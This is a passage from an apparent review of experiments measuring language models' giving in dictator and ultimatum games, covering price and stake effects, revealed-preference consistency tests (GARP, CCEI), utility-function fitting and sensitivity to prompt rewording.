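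The correlation of −0.951 doesn't distinguish a model that responds to price from one that ignores it. A model that put 50 points on each side every time would score −1, since 50 points buy less of whatever has the higher price. The utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices is more informative. In the game with 100 tokens, it implies gifts of about 17, 48 and 80 at the three multipliers, close to the last row of the table, whereas the function they fitted to people implies about 10, 18 and 30. So in this experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have moved points towards the lower-priced side, while Dodivers and Rafai found a fixed focal point. The prompts differed, and the instruction to act as a human may have mattered.

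### Price is different from stake size

Raising the sum from $100 to $1,000 leaves the price of giving at 1. Every chooser in the table would give away the same share of the larger sum, so if a model's share changes with the stake, something other than the preferences in the table must explain it. Extra money may matter less to the model when the sum is large, or the model may be reacting to the digits. A multiplier changes both the price and the stake, so their effects are easy to confuse. At m = 4, the two players can earn up to 400 points between them, compared with 100 at m = 1. A control with 400 tokens at a price of 1 shows how much of any difference comes from the larger sums alone.

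Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share when it had a larger amount to divide, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. This is a stake effect, and it doesn't show how Gemini would respond if giving cost it less.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) is the most thorough study of stakes. They adapted an experiment from villages in Northeast India, where proposers in the ultimatum game offered 24 per cent of 20 rupees but only 12 per cent of 20,000. They tested ten models in the dictator and ultimatum games at five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with the price of giving always 1. The table shows the average percentage that four of the models gave. Each entry averages about 300 replies.

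| Model and game | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, dictator | 45.7 | 38.5 | 12.7 | 26.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.1, ultimatum | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5, dictator | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, ultimatum | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4, dictator | 49.0 | 48.3 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4, ultimatum | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
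| DeepSeek-R1, dictator | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, ultimatum | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

In the dictator game, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 gave about half of the smallest and largest sums but much less of 2,000 rupees. A preference about money probably would not produce this pattern. The models seem more likely to be reacting to particular numbers, which is one reason to test several stakes at each price.

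The prompts also pushed the models around. Following the wording of the Indian experiment, they pointed out that a proposer who wants to leave with as much money as possible should offer the minimum, and they added an instruction to respond as if human. DeepSeek-R1's refusal to give anything may therefore reflect obedience as much as indifference to the recipient. (Anyone who wants to repeat the study should also know that its appendix lists the identifiers of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for the models it calls Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.)

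### Giving to avoid a refusal

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who cares only about its own payoff may still offer a large share to avoid a refusal. In the dictator game, the recipient can't refuse, so comparing the same model's gifts in the two games gives a rough idea of how much of its generosity is strategic.

In Polachek and colleagues' study, five of the ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. At 2,000 rupees, GPT-5.1 offered 42.6 per cent when the other player could reject the offer and 12.7 per cent when they couldn't, so about 30 percentage points of the offer depended on the threat of rejection. In the reasoning it writes before answering, DeepSeek-R1 worked through how little it could offer without being rejected.

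The other five models mostly gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to tell the two games apart. Sonnet 4.5 fits this group poorly, since at 2,000 rupees it offered twice as much in the ultimatum game. A difference in the prompts could also explain the results for GPT-4 and the rest. Only the ultimatum prompt included the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, however low. A model that accepted this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game, even though the responder could refuse.

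*How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) also varied the stakes in the ultimatum game and whether the opponent was a person or an AI system. Some of the models' offers were generous enough to look altruistic, but the models' reasoning was about the risk that the other player would refuse. Generous ultimatum offers are thus poor evidence of concern for the recipient. Adding a multiplier would not fix this, because it would change both the price of giving and what the responder loses by refusing. Price tests are cleaner in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

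### Misread multipliers, slips and habits

A multiplier makes the game harder to understand, and a mistake can look like a preference. Suppose an equaliser reads the multiplier the wrong way round, taking 4 as 0.25 and 0.25 as 4. It then passes 20, 50 and 80 tokens instead of 80, 50 and 20. An equaliser that understands the game but reports the recipient's points instead of the tokens it passes gives the same three numbers. Either mistake makes an equaliser look like the player in the last row of the table, who passes 18, 46 and 78. A researcher would then report that the model responds to efficiency when it was trying to equalise payoffs.

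Arithmetic errors are less serious, but they make the pattern of choices harder to interpret. To equalize payoffs at m = 4, a model has to divide 100 by 5 and pass 20 tokens. If it divides by 4 instead, it passes 25 tokens, keeps 75 points and leaves the recipient with 100. People make such errors too, and Andreoni and Miller gave their subjects calculators.

Comprehension questions catch most of these errors. Before the choice, the researcher asks how many points each player would have if the giver passed 30 of its 100 tokens at m = 4. The giver would have 70 and the recipient 120, but a model that has inverted the multiplier will answer 7.5 for the recipient. The researcher can also ask how many tokens the giver must pass to leave the recipient with 60 points. The correct answer is 15, and a model that answers 60 has confused tokens with points. Since these questions also draw attention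 to the recipient's payoff, some runs should leave them out to see whether the gifts change.

Comprehension questions have to use the same wording and numbers as the game. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo three of them, 25 times each, and it answered correctly every time. In their standard prompt, they stated how many units one point would buy. When they instead gave the same prices as the number of points needed for one unit, the correlation between price and purchases went from −0.951 to +0.267, so the model tended slightly to buy more of whichever payoff cost more.

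Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on an even split because the phrase is common in texts about dividing things. That can't be the whole explanation, because an even split of the points scores −1 under either wording. The model may have kept putting more points on the side with the larger number, even though that number now marked the more expensive side instead of the cheaper one. Whatever the cause, the model answered questions about the standard prompt correctly and still went wrong on the reworded one.

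Listing the payoffs for each option would spare a model the arithmetic, but the order of the options may then affect its choice. When Chen and colleagues offered eleven ready-made allocations to choose from, the correlation weakened to −0.519. They suspect that the model favoured the first or last option.

A model may answer every comprehension question correctly and still pass 50 tokens because 50 is a familiar number. Changing the budget exposes this habit. With 130 tokens, an equaliser passes 104, 65 and 26 at the three multipliers, and a model that always gives half passes 65 each time, so a reply of 50 fits neither rule. Another check is to ask how many tokens the giver will keep instead of how many it will pass. At m = 4 the equaliser's answer should change from 26 to 104, while a model that answers with a familiar number will probably give the same one to both questions.

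Whichever checks researchers use, they should decide whether to discard a run based on the model's comprehension answers, never on its gift. Discarding every run in which the model passed fewer tokens at a lower price, on the assumption that it misunderstood, would remove all the equalisers.

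## Testing whether the choices fit one utility function

A model can respond to the price of giving and still make contradictory choices. It might choose division A of the points when division B was available for fewer tokens, then, at different prices, choose B when A was available for fewer. No ranking of outcomes explains both choices, so there is no stable preference to measure. Economists check for such contradictions before they estimate a utility function. If a set of choices has none, at least one utility function fits all of them, and a researcher can estimate how much weight it gives the recipient's payoff.

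### Giving as a purchase

The method comes from the study of consumer choice. *Altruistic Preferences in the Dictator Game* (Xue and Ohtsubo, 2020) explains it with a shopper who has 1,000 yen. When apples cost 200 yen and oranges 100, the shopper buys four apples and two oranges. Two apples and four oranges would have cost only 800 yen, so the shopper evidently prefers the basket with more apples. When the prices swap, the shopper buys two apples and four oranges for 1,000 yen, although the first basket would now cost 800. This choice implies the opposite preference, so no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

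In a dictator game with a multiplier, the tokens are the income and the two players' payoffs are the goods. If a token is worth 2 points to the recipient, each point for the recipient costs half a token.

Suppose a giver twice divides 100 tokens between itself and a recipient. The first time, each token is worth 1 point to the giver and 2 to the recipient. The giver keeps 80 tokens, so it gets 80 points and the recipient gets 40. The second time, each token is worth 2 points to the giver and 1 to the recipient. The giver keeps 20 tokens, so it gets 40 points and the recipient gets 80.

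When each token bought one point for the giver or two for the recipient, the giver chose payoffs of (80, 40), with its own points listed first. Payoffs of (40, 80) would have taken 40 + 40 = 80 tokens and left 20 to spend, so the giver apparently prefers (80, 40). When each token instead bought two points for the giver or one for the recipient, (80, 40) would also have taken 40 + 40 = 80 tokens and left 20, but the giver chose (40, 80).

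A giver can pass more tokens when giving is expensive without contradicting itself, as an equaliser does. The equaliser passes 33 tokens in the cheap budget and 67 in the expensive one, and the payoffs are (66.7, 66.7) both times. The contradictory giver passes fewer than 33 tokens when giving is cheap, finishing ahead of the recipient, and more than 67 when it is expensive, finishing behind.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of choices. Choosing x directly reveals a preference for x over y if y would have cost no more. If the giver's choices also reveal a preference for y over z, they indirectly reveal a preference for x over z, and these chains can be longer. The choices satisfy GARP if, whenever they reveal a preference for x over y, directly or indirectly, the giver never chose y when x would have cost strictly less. With only two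 payoffs to buy, a researcher can check for contradictions by comparing choices in pairs. If the game has a second recipient, the researcher also needs to check longer chains.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the payoffs fits all of them. Satisfying GARP doesn't identify a single function, because many can fit the same finite set of choices (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

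### Measuring how bad a contradiction is

GARP either holds or fails, and a single careless answer can make it fail. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the failure is. To calculate it, a researcher counts a choice as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of the tokens spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the worked example, each rejected bundle would have cost 80 of the 100 tokens, so the contradiction remains for any e above 0.80 and disappears at 0.80. The CCEI is therefore 0.80, which means the giver chose as if it was willing to waste a fifth of its budget.

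By convention, a score below 0.95 is a severe violation. Andreoni and Miller's three inconsistent students fell below that line, and another 15 had milder violations. In Xue and Ohtsubo's study, 12 of the 78 Japanese students who played for small sums had violations, which were severe in two cases. Of the 58 who played for larger sums, 11 had violations, which were severe in five cases.

A CCEI of 1 doesn't guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose the giver chooses (80, 40) in the cheap budget, as before, but splits the payoffs evenly in the dear one, at (66.7, 66.7). The even split would have cost exactly 100 tokens in the cheap budget, so choosing (80, 40) there reveals a preference for it over the even split. In the dear budget, (80, 40) would have cost only 80 tokens, but the giver chose the even split. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because the smallest reduction in e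 puts the even split outside the cheap budget and removes the violation. This is a risk in giving experiments because mirrored budgets cross exactly where payoffs are equal, and many givers choose that point. Twelve of the 23 inconsistent students in Xue and Ohtsubo's two experiments had violations of this kind.

Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws the prices at random, every choice uses up its budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and income. The last condition is doubtful when a language model answers the questions in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. The simplest safeguard is to report both the CCEI and whether GARP holds.

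The CCEI depends on the worst contradiction in the set, so one slip among 25 answers can lower the score of a model that is otherwise perfectly consistent. To account for such mistakes, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate a utility function together with parameters for occasional random choices, a tendency to repeat the last action, and how reliably the model picks the option it values most. This keeps some of the errors out of the estimated preference, but the researcher has to assume what form the errors take.

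### Whether a random chooser would pass

A high consistency score means little if random choices would usually earn one too. In the worked example, a giver who chose at random would contradict itself only by keeping more than 66.7 tokens when giving is cheap and fewer than 33.3 when giving is expensive. Each happens a third of the time, so a random giver would contradict itself in only one case out of nine.

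Stephen Bronars proposed the standard check in 1987: simulate choosers who pick a random point on every budget, and count how many fail. With 25 budgets, a contradiction could appear in any of 300 pairs. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9 per cent of simulated choosers violated GARP on their budgets. Even Andreoni and Miller's eleven budgets are enough to detect random choosers easily. In a simulation of 50,000, random choosers averaged 17 violations each, compared with about 0.5 and 1.5 among the Japanese students.

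Budgets that differ only in size can't reveal inconsistent choices. The dictator game in *Sparks of Rationality* uses pots from $5 to $15, and each dollar given costs one dollar. A division of $15 never fits into a pot of $5, so no pattern of gifts can violate GARP. The same is true of Polachek and colleagues' five stakes, where even GPT-5.1's erratic gifts would get a perfect consistency score of 1. Testing consistency requires varying the price of giving so that the budgets cross.

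Bronars' check only rules out random choice, and a model with a simple rule is not choosing at random.

### Estimating the weights

Once a set of choices passes, researchers usually fit a utility function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

U = [α·k^ρ + (1 − α)·r^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here k is the giver's payoff and r the recipient's. The self-weight α runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 treats both payoffs alike. The equality-efficiency parameter ρ sets how willing the giver is to accept a larger gap between the payoffs for a larger total. With α at 0.5, a player with ρ = 1 maximises the total, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity the player comes closer to equalising the payoffs. Near ρ = 0, the player passes about the same share of the tokens at every price. The player with the score √k + 0.93√r, who gave $46.40 in the standard game, is a CES player with ρ = 0.5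 and α = 0.518.

With 100 tokens, each worth 1 point to the giver and m points to the recipient, the best gift g satisfies

g/(100 − g) = [((1 − α)/α)·m^ρ]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

At m = 1 the formula depends on α and ρ together, so one gift in the standard game fits many combinations of the two. Gifts at two or more prices can separate α from ρ.

### GPT-3.5 and its four sets of budgets

Chen and colleagues ran this procedure on GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The model is long out of date, but later experiments still use theirs as a template. They drew the exchange rates for the 25 budgets at random, with a point worth between 10 cents and a dollar to each player. They ran the series 100 times, with the randomness of the replies set to the minimum.

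In 81 of the 100 series, the model's choices never violated GARP. The average CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for a representative sample of Americans who faced the same kind of budgets. Raising the randomness setting to 0.5 or 1 didn't clearly change the score, though at 1 nearly a tenth of the replies were invalid. Telling the model to decide as a woman, an elderly person or someone with only elementary schooling changed neither the score nor the fitted preferences.

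The fitted self-weight was 0.512 for GPT-3.5 and 0.735 for people, and the equality-efficiency parameter was 0.520 for the model and 0.330 for people. With the model's values, the formula gives gifts of about 17, 48 and 80 tokens at the three multipliers. At m = 4, for example, (1 − α)/α is 0.953 and 4^0.520 is 2.056, so their product is 1.96. Raising that to the power 1/0.48 gives 4.06 tokens given for each token kept, or a gift of about 80. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more other-regarding than people and cares more about efficiency.

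The paper's own data suggest a less favorable interpretation. The model also received the same kind of budgets for three other pairs of goods: returns from two risky assets, money today and money in a month, and meat and tomatoes. In these tests, α is the weight on the better outcome for risk, on today for time, and on meat for food.

| Goods | GPT-3.5 CCEI | People's CCEI | GPT-3.5 CCEI, prices reworded | GPT-3.5 α and ρ | People's α and ρ |
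|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own and other's payoff | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.512, 0.520 | 0.735, 0.330 |
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.508, 0.488 | 0.618, 0.335 |
| Today and next month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.504, 0.466 | 0.513, 0.981 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.501, 0.491 | 0.583, 0.386 |

People's parameters differ a lot between kinds of choice, as we would expect if they feel differently about strangers than about food. GPT-3.5's two parameters are both close to 0.5 for every kind of choice. A chooser with both at exactly 0.5 splits the points in proportion to what a point is worth to each side. If a point is worth 80 cents to the chooser and 20 cents to the other person, the chooser keeps 80 points and passes 20. One of the comprehension questions used these rates, and in the example reply that Chen and colleagues print, the model chose this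 split and explained that it would maximise its own return.

The simplest explanation is that GPT-3.5 habitually divided points in the ratio of the two numbers in the question, regardless of what the points were for. This habit satisfies GARP, and a researcher who looked only at the giving budgets would interpret it as nearly equal concern for self and other. The evidence is indirect, because different choices can produce similar fitted parameters. But it is a good reason to run the same budgets on goods that involve no other person. If the fitted function is the same, the recipient probably did not shape the choices.

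The equaliser that misreads the multiplier passes 20, 50 and 80 tokens as a result, and it also has an α and a ρ of exactly 0.5. Its gifts satisfy GARP, so the consistency test doesn't detect a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time.

### The same prices in other words

Rewording prices from dollars per point to points per dollar, which disrupted GPT-3.5's response to price, also made its choices less consistent. The average CCEI for giving fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 per cent of the giving series scored below 0.9. For the other three kinds of goods, between a third and a half of the series scored below 0.9. The new wording made people less consistent too, but the model's scores fell further.

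Strictly dividing points in the ratio of the numbers on the page wouldn't produce this collapse. With 1.25 points per dollar for the model and 5 for the other person, the model would keep 20 points and pass 80, and each side would get $16. The payoffs would be equal at every price, so the CCEI would be 1. In the printed example for this wording, the model instead gave the other person nothing, because keeping all the points was better for itself. The ratio rule may explain the consistent choices under the standard wording, but the model didn't strictly follow it once the wording changed.

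Choosing from a list of eleven divisions lowered the CCEI for giving to 0.871. Chen and colleagues fitted no utility function in either variation because the scores were too low for them to be sure that one existed. It is right to test consistency before fitting, because a fitting program will return an α and a ρ for any set of numbers, including random ones.

### Later models on the same budgets

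In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, some of the same researchers repeated the test in 2025 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models received the 25 questions one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still in view. One variation put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and another listed 21 possible divisions for each question. The table gives the average CCEI for giving.

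| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | List of 21 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In earlier experiments with comparable budgets, groups of people had average consistency scores between 0.860 and 0.967. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored above that range in every format. Llama, the model that gave away $46.40, was as consistent as the best human groups when it answered one question at a time, but less consistent than any of the groups when it answered all 25 at once. A researcher who tested Llama in only one format would misjudge how far to trust a utility function fitted to its choices.

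When models answer questions one at a time in one conversation, some of their consistency may come from continuing the pattern of their earlier answers. Asking each question in a new conversation and testing the pooled answers would show how much.

The researchers gave the models personas that varied in sex, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and none significantly changed any model's CCEI. In a separate set of games, which included the dictator game, the same personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36 per cent of comparisons, and occupations changed them in 48 per cent. So a model can behave differently as each character and still choose consistently. But Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which assigning expert personas, such as a biotechnologist or an economist, made choices much less consistent. He recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, because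 there is no reason to expect two characters to share a utility function.

### Testing the axioms one by one

Consistency also depends on how a question presents its options, which GARP tests on budgets don't isolate. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examined this in twelve models by offering them portfolios with different returns and risks. The paper studied attitudes to risk, not giving, but the assumptions it tested underlie any utility function. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in a separate session, so no model could copy its earlier answers.

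All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. Their rankings were also largely free of cycles. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no cycles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 0.857 out of 1.

The models did much worse when the question changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster offered each model two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. An indifferent chooser would pick each label half the time, for a score of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.009 because it nearly always picked the same label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, but it did for every model. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B.

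Llama scored well partly because its preferences were weak. One more percentage point of expected return moved the log-odds of its choice by 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4. The scores measure how far the odds shift, so a model that barely distinguishes between portfolios gets a good score because its odds shift little.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. This is a minor problem for portfolio choices but a serious one for giving, because a model that values a point equally whoever receives it is indifferent between all splits in the standard dictator game. The order of the options, or an irrelevant extra option, could then determine how generous the model looks.

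### Recent estimates of giving

Cook and colleagues published estimates for newer models in December 2025. Most of the models favoured equal splits in dictator-style games, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's usually is. In the utility function used, a player who is ahead loses β points of utility for each point of the gap. Passing one token takes 1 point from that player and gives the other player m points, which narrows the gap by 1 + m. Passing therefore raises the player's utility if β(1 + m) is more than 1.

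At a price of 1, any β above 0.5 therefore produces an even split, so a model that always splits $100 evenly shows only that its β is at least 0.5. Other prices narrow the range. If the model still equalises payoffs when a token is worth only a quarter of a point to the recipient, its β must be at least 0.8. A high β estimated from even splits at a single price therefore needs support from choices under other budgets.

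Abels and colleagues tested models with 15 standard instruments for measuring preferences, including giving budgets like Andreoni and Miller's. The estimated preferences did not consistently predict how the same models played games about shared resources. So a utility function that fits the choices it was estimated from may still predict other choices poorly.

### Rules that always pass

A model that always passes half its tokens scores 1, because its gifts maximise the product of the two payoffs. So does a model that never gives anything, since its choices maximise its own payoff. In fact, several simple rules pass, and each has a utility function that reproduces it exactly:

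| Rule the model follows | Utility function that fits | α and ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | k | α = 1 |
| Pass half the tokens | k × r | 0.5, and ρ near 0 |
| Split tokens in proportion to their values | √k + √r | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Make the payoffs equal | the smaller of k and r | 0.5, and ρ very negative |

The half-the-tokens rule is the most misleading case. A model following it never considers how much the recipient gets, yet the function that fits its choices gives the recipient's payoff the same weight as the model's own. A researcher who took that estimate at face value would report that the model is a perfectly impartial altruist. Xue and Ohtsubo similarly note that a habit of dividing things equally would produce the consistency they found in the students they studied.

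The test is useful mainly when a model fails it. If a model scores 0.70, as GPT-3.5 did with the reworded prices, no single utility function fits its choices, and any weight on the recipient estimated from them is meaningless. If a model scores 1, the weight can be estimated, but the choices could come from either a rule or concern for the recipient.

High scores may also become easier to achieve, because developers could train models to get them. Andrews proposes using 1 minus the CCEI as a training penalty, which would need no human feedback. He stresses that this would make a model coherent without making its objectives good.

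Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting its parameters with further training, to act on one of two target attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one more cautious. The model's choices then matched the targets closely. Researchers could use the same technique to check their tests of giving. They could train one copy of a model to maximise a function that includes the recipient's payoff, and another to pass half the tokens whatever they are worth. Both copies should score close to 1 on consistency, but the researchers would know in advance which one their other tests ought to identify as caring about the recipient.

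## Rewording the game while keeping the payoffs

If a model chooses by what each party receives, it should give the same answer to any two descriptions of a game that offer the same options and payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions as payoff-equivalent if renaming the options in one produces the options in the other, and every combination of choices then pays each player the same. In a test of this kind, GPT-3.5's choices between budgets became much less consistent when the same prices were quoted the other way round.

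The criterion has an exception when several options are equally good. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, prove that a decision maker who always picks the best option, judged only by payoffs, must behave identically in all equivalent versions of a game, provided there is only one best option. The proof doesn't cover a model that values a dollar equally whoever receives it, because every split of $100 is equally good for it. When giving someone a dollar costs more or less than a dollar, such a model has a single best choice, so rewording tests are more informative there.

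### Which changes should not matter

Some changes carry no information about who gets what, such as calling a player "Participant 365" or "Employee 47", reversing the order of the options, altering the punctuation, or asking for a bare number instead of a sentence. For example, Zhang and colleagues worded their $100 question two ways, calling the model's answer either the allocation for the other player or the payment that player receives.

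Other changes keep the payoffs the same but would give a person who cares about others a reason to choose differently. Most people care whether the recipient is a friend or a stranger, is in need, or helped to earn the money. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates changes that are relevant to the claim under test from those that aren't. If a result changes with a relevant condition, the claim holds only under some conditions, whereas a result that changes with an irrelevant one depends on how the experimenter happened to write the prompt.

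Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took cooperation rates from the published charts of a 2024 study in which models played the same games, framed either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 business games and in about 99 per cent of the games between friends. Many people would also treat friends better than business rivals, so this difference is poor evidence that GPT-4 ignores other players' interests. GPT-3.5 changed its behaviour least, but only because it cooperated little in either setting.

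Rewording a game can accidentally change who seems entitled to the money, even when the payoffs stay the same. One of Dong and colleagues' dictator stories describes the money as a surprise performance bonus, and another as funds left over from a research project. A bonus sounds earned, while leftover funds sound like something others might have a claim to. People react to such hints. In a classroom dictator game reported in *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, which used only standard instructions, students gave away 52 per cent on average when the wording made the task seem to be about distributing money, and 35 per cent when it made the task seem to be about generosity.

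Translating the game may also change a model's choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that models cooperated at different rates and responded differently to the size of the stakes in different languages. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the players' objective differently from the others, so language alone may not explain the differences.

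The dictator game suits these tests better than most other games because the dictator doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, so a change in the gift can't come from changed expectations. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a friendlier description can change what a player expects the other to do, and so which choice makes sense. Social labels such as "community game" raise cooperation among people in the Prisoner's Dilemma but don't seem to change how much they give as dictators. Morally loaded names for the options, such as "steal" and "donate", do change how much they give.

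### Fitting a rule to some versions and testing it on another

Portability is how well a rule fitted to choices in some versions of a game predicts choices in another version with equivalent payoffs. Dong and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, measured it for seven games. Each game had a base version and 40 alternative stories, most of which ChatGPT wrote. In the dictator game, the sum to divide varied at random between $250 and $2,000, and the models answered several times at each sum.

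The researchers then held out one story and pooled the choices from a random selection of the others. They fitted a straight line to the pooled choices to predict the gift from the sum available, and a second line to 70 per cent of the choices in the held-out story. They used both lines to predict the remaining 30 per cent. If the model responds only to the money, the two lines should agree apart from sampling error.

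To compare the lines, they used the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|

Here a is the gift the model made, and b is which of 20 bands the predicted gift falls into. P is the share of cases with that gift and band when the prediction comes from the other stories' line, and Q is the same share when it comes from the held-out story's own line. The sum runs over all combinations of a and b. The distance is 0 if P and Q are the same for every combination and 1 if they never overlap. On any 0-to-1 scale for scoring predictions against choices, the two lines' average scores can differ by at most this distance.

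The table gives the average distance for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano. The last column shows how much the distance changed when the models were prompted to reason step by step before answering.

| Game | What the model chooses | Possible answers | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | One of two gambles | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
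| Normal form | One of two moves against another player | 2 | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Beauty contest | A number near a set multiple of the group's average | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | A contribution to a pool that grows and is shared | 301 to 2,001 | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | An offer that the other player can refuse | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | A gift | 251 to 2,001 | 0.525 | +0.012 |
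| Trust | A sum to send to a partner, who may return some | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The average distance across all seven games was 0.349, ranging from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326, but it raised the distance slightly in the dictator game, and by 0.121 for Gemma. About a fifth of the models' reasoning in the dictator game never mentioned the sum to be divided. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, had low distances of 0.049 to 0.129. It played only the lottery, normal-form and beauty-contest games, so these results don't show whether stronger reasoning makes giving more portable.

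### What a distance of 0.525 means for gifts

Dong and colleagues conclude that games which invite thoughts of fairness and cooperation are the least portable. That may be right, but the measure makes this result more likely. In the dictator game, most gifts in the test data are different dollar amounts, so the distance is close to the proportion of gifts for which the two lines' predictions fall into different bands. The bands are so narrow that a small difference in giving can produce a large distance. Suppose a model gives exactly 50 per cent in most stories and exactly 48 per cent in the held-out one. The bands are then about $43 wide, and for a sum of $1,000 the predictions are $500 and $480, which fall into different bands nearly half the time. Over the full range of sums, the distance is about 0.50.

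A two-point change in generosity can therefore produce almost all of the dictator game's distance of 0.525. In a game with two possible answers, most of the mismatches cancel out, so an equally small change would have little effect on the distance. The four games with the most possible answers also have the four largest distances.

Another of the paper's measures suggests that wording has a much smaller effect. Averaged over games and models, the line from the other stories made errors about 3 per cent larger than the held-out story's own line did, and about 1 per cent larger when the models reasoned first. The largest gaps were in the ultimatum, trust and normal-form games, so the dictator game's was at most 2.6 per cent. This measure can understate the effect, however, because wide scatter in a model's replies around both lines hides real differences between them. The Chicago results are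 good evidence that wording affects these models' gifts, but they don't establish that the effect is large.

In every dictator story, each unit the model gave up added one unit to the recipient's payoff. A model that always gave half would have been perfectly portable from one story to another, whether or not it cared about the recipient.

### Neutral rewordings of the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues focused more on changes that should not affect the model's choice. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator question by hand and asked each one ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's general behaviour.

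DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split under every condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave very different amounts after subtle changes in wording, and it was far more generous when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so concern for the recipient can't explain the difference.

Short system prompts, such as one that only calls the model a helpful assistant, made little difference to any model except Mixtral. Longer ones made more difference. The DeepSeek and Grok chatbots' own system prompts made several models more generous, while Claude's had little effect. Long system prompts describe a character in some detail, so adding one is more like giving the model a new role than rewording the game.

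The study has two weaknesses as a test of wording. Its plots pool the ten versions with the ten repetitions of each, so they don't separate the effect of wording from random variation in the replies. Each model also extracted the numbers from its own free-form answers, so a model that misread its replies would look erratic even if its choices were steady.

### Audits of cooperation games

The largest effects of presentation come from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play it for ten rounds. They gave the models a strategic persona (a short description of the character to play) and varied whether it was written as plain prose, a bullet list or a table. They also varied how the prompt described the two moves and how it laid out the results of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference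 in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
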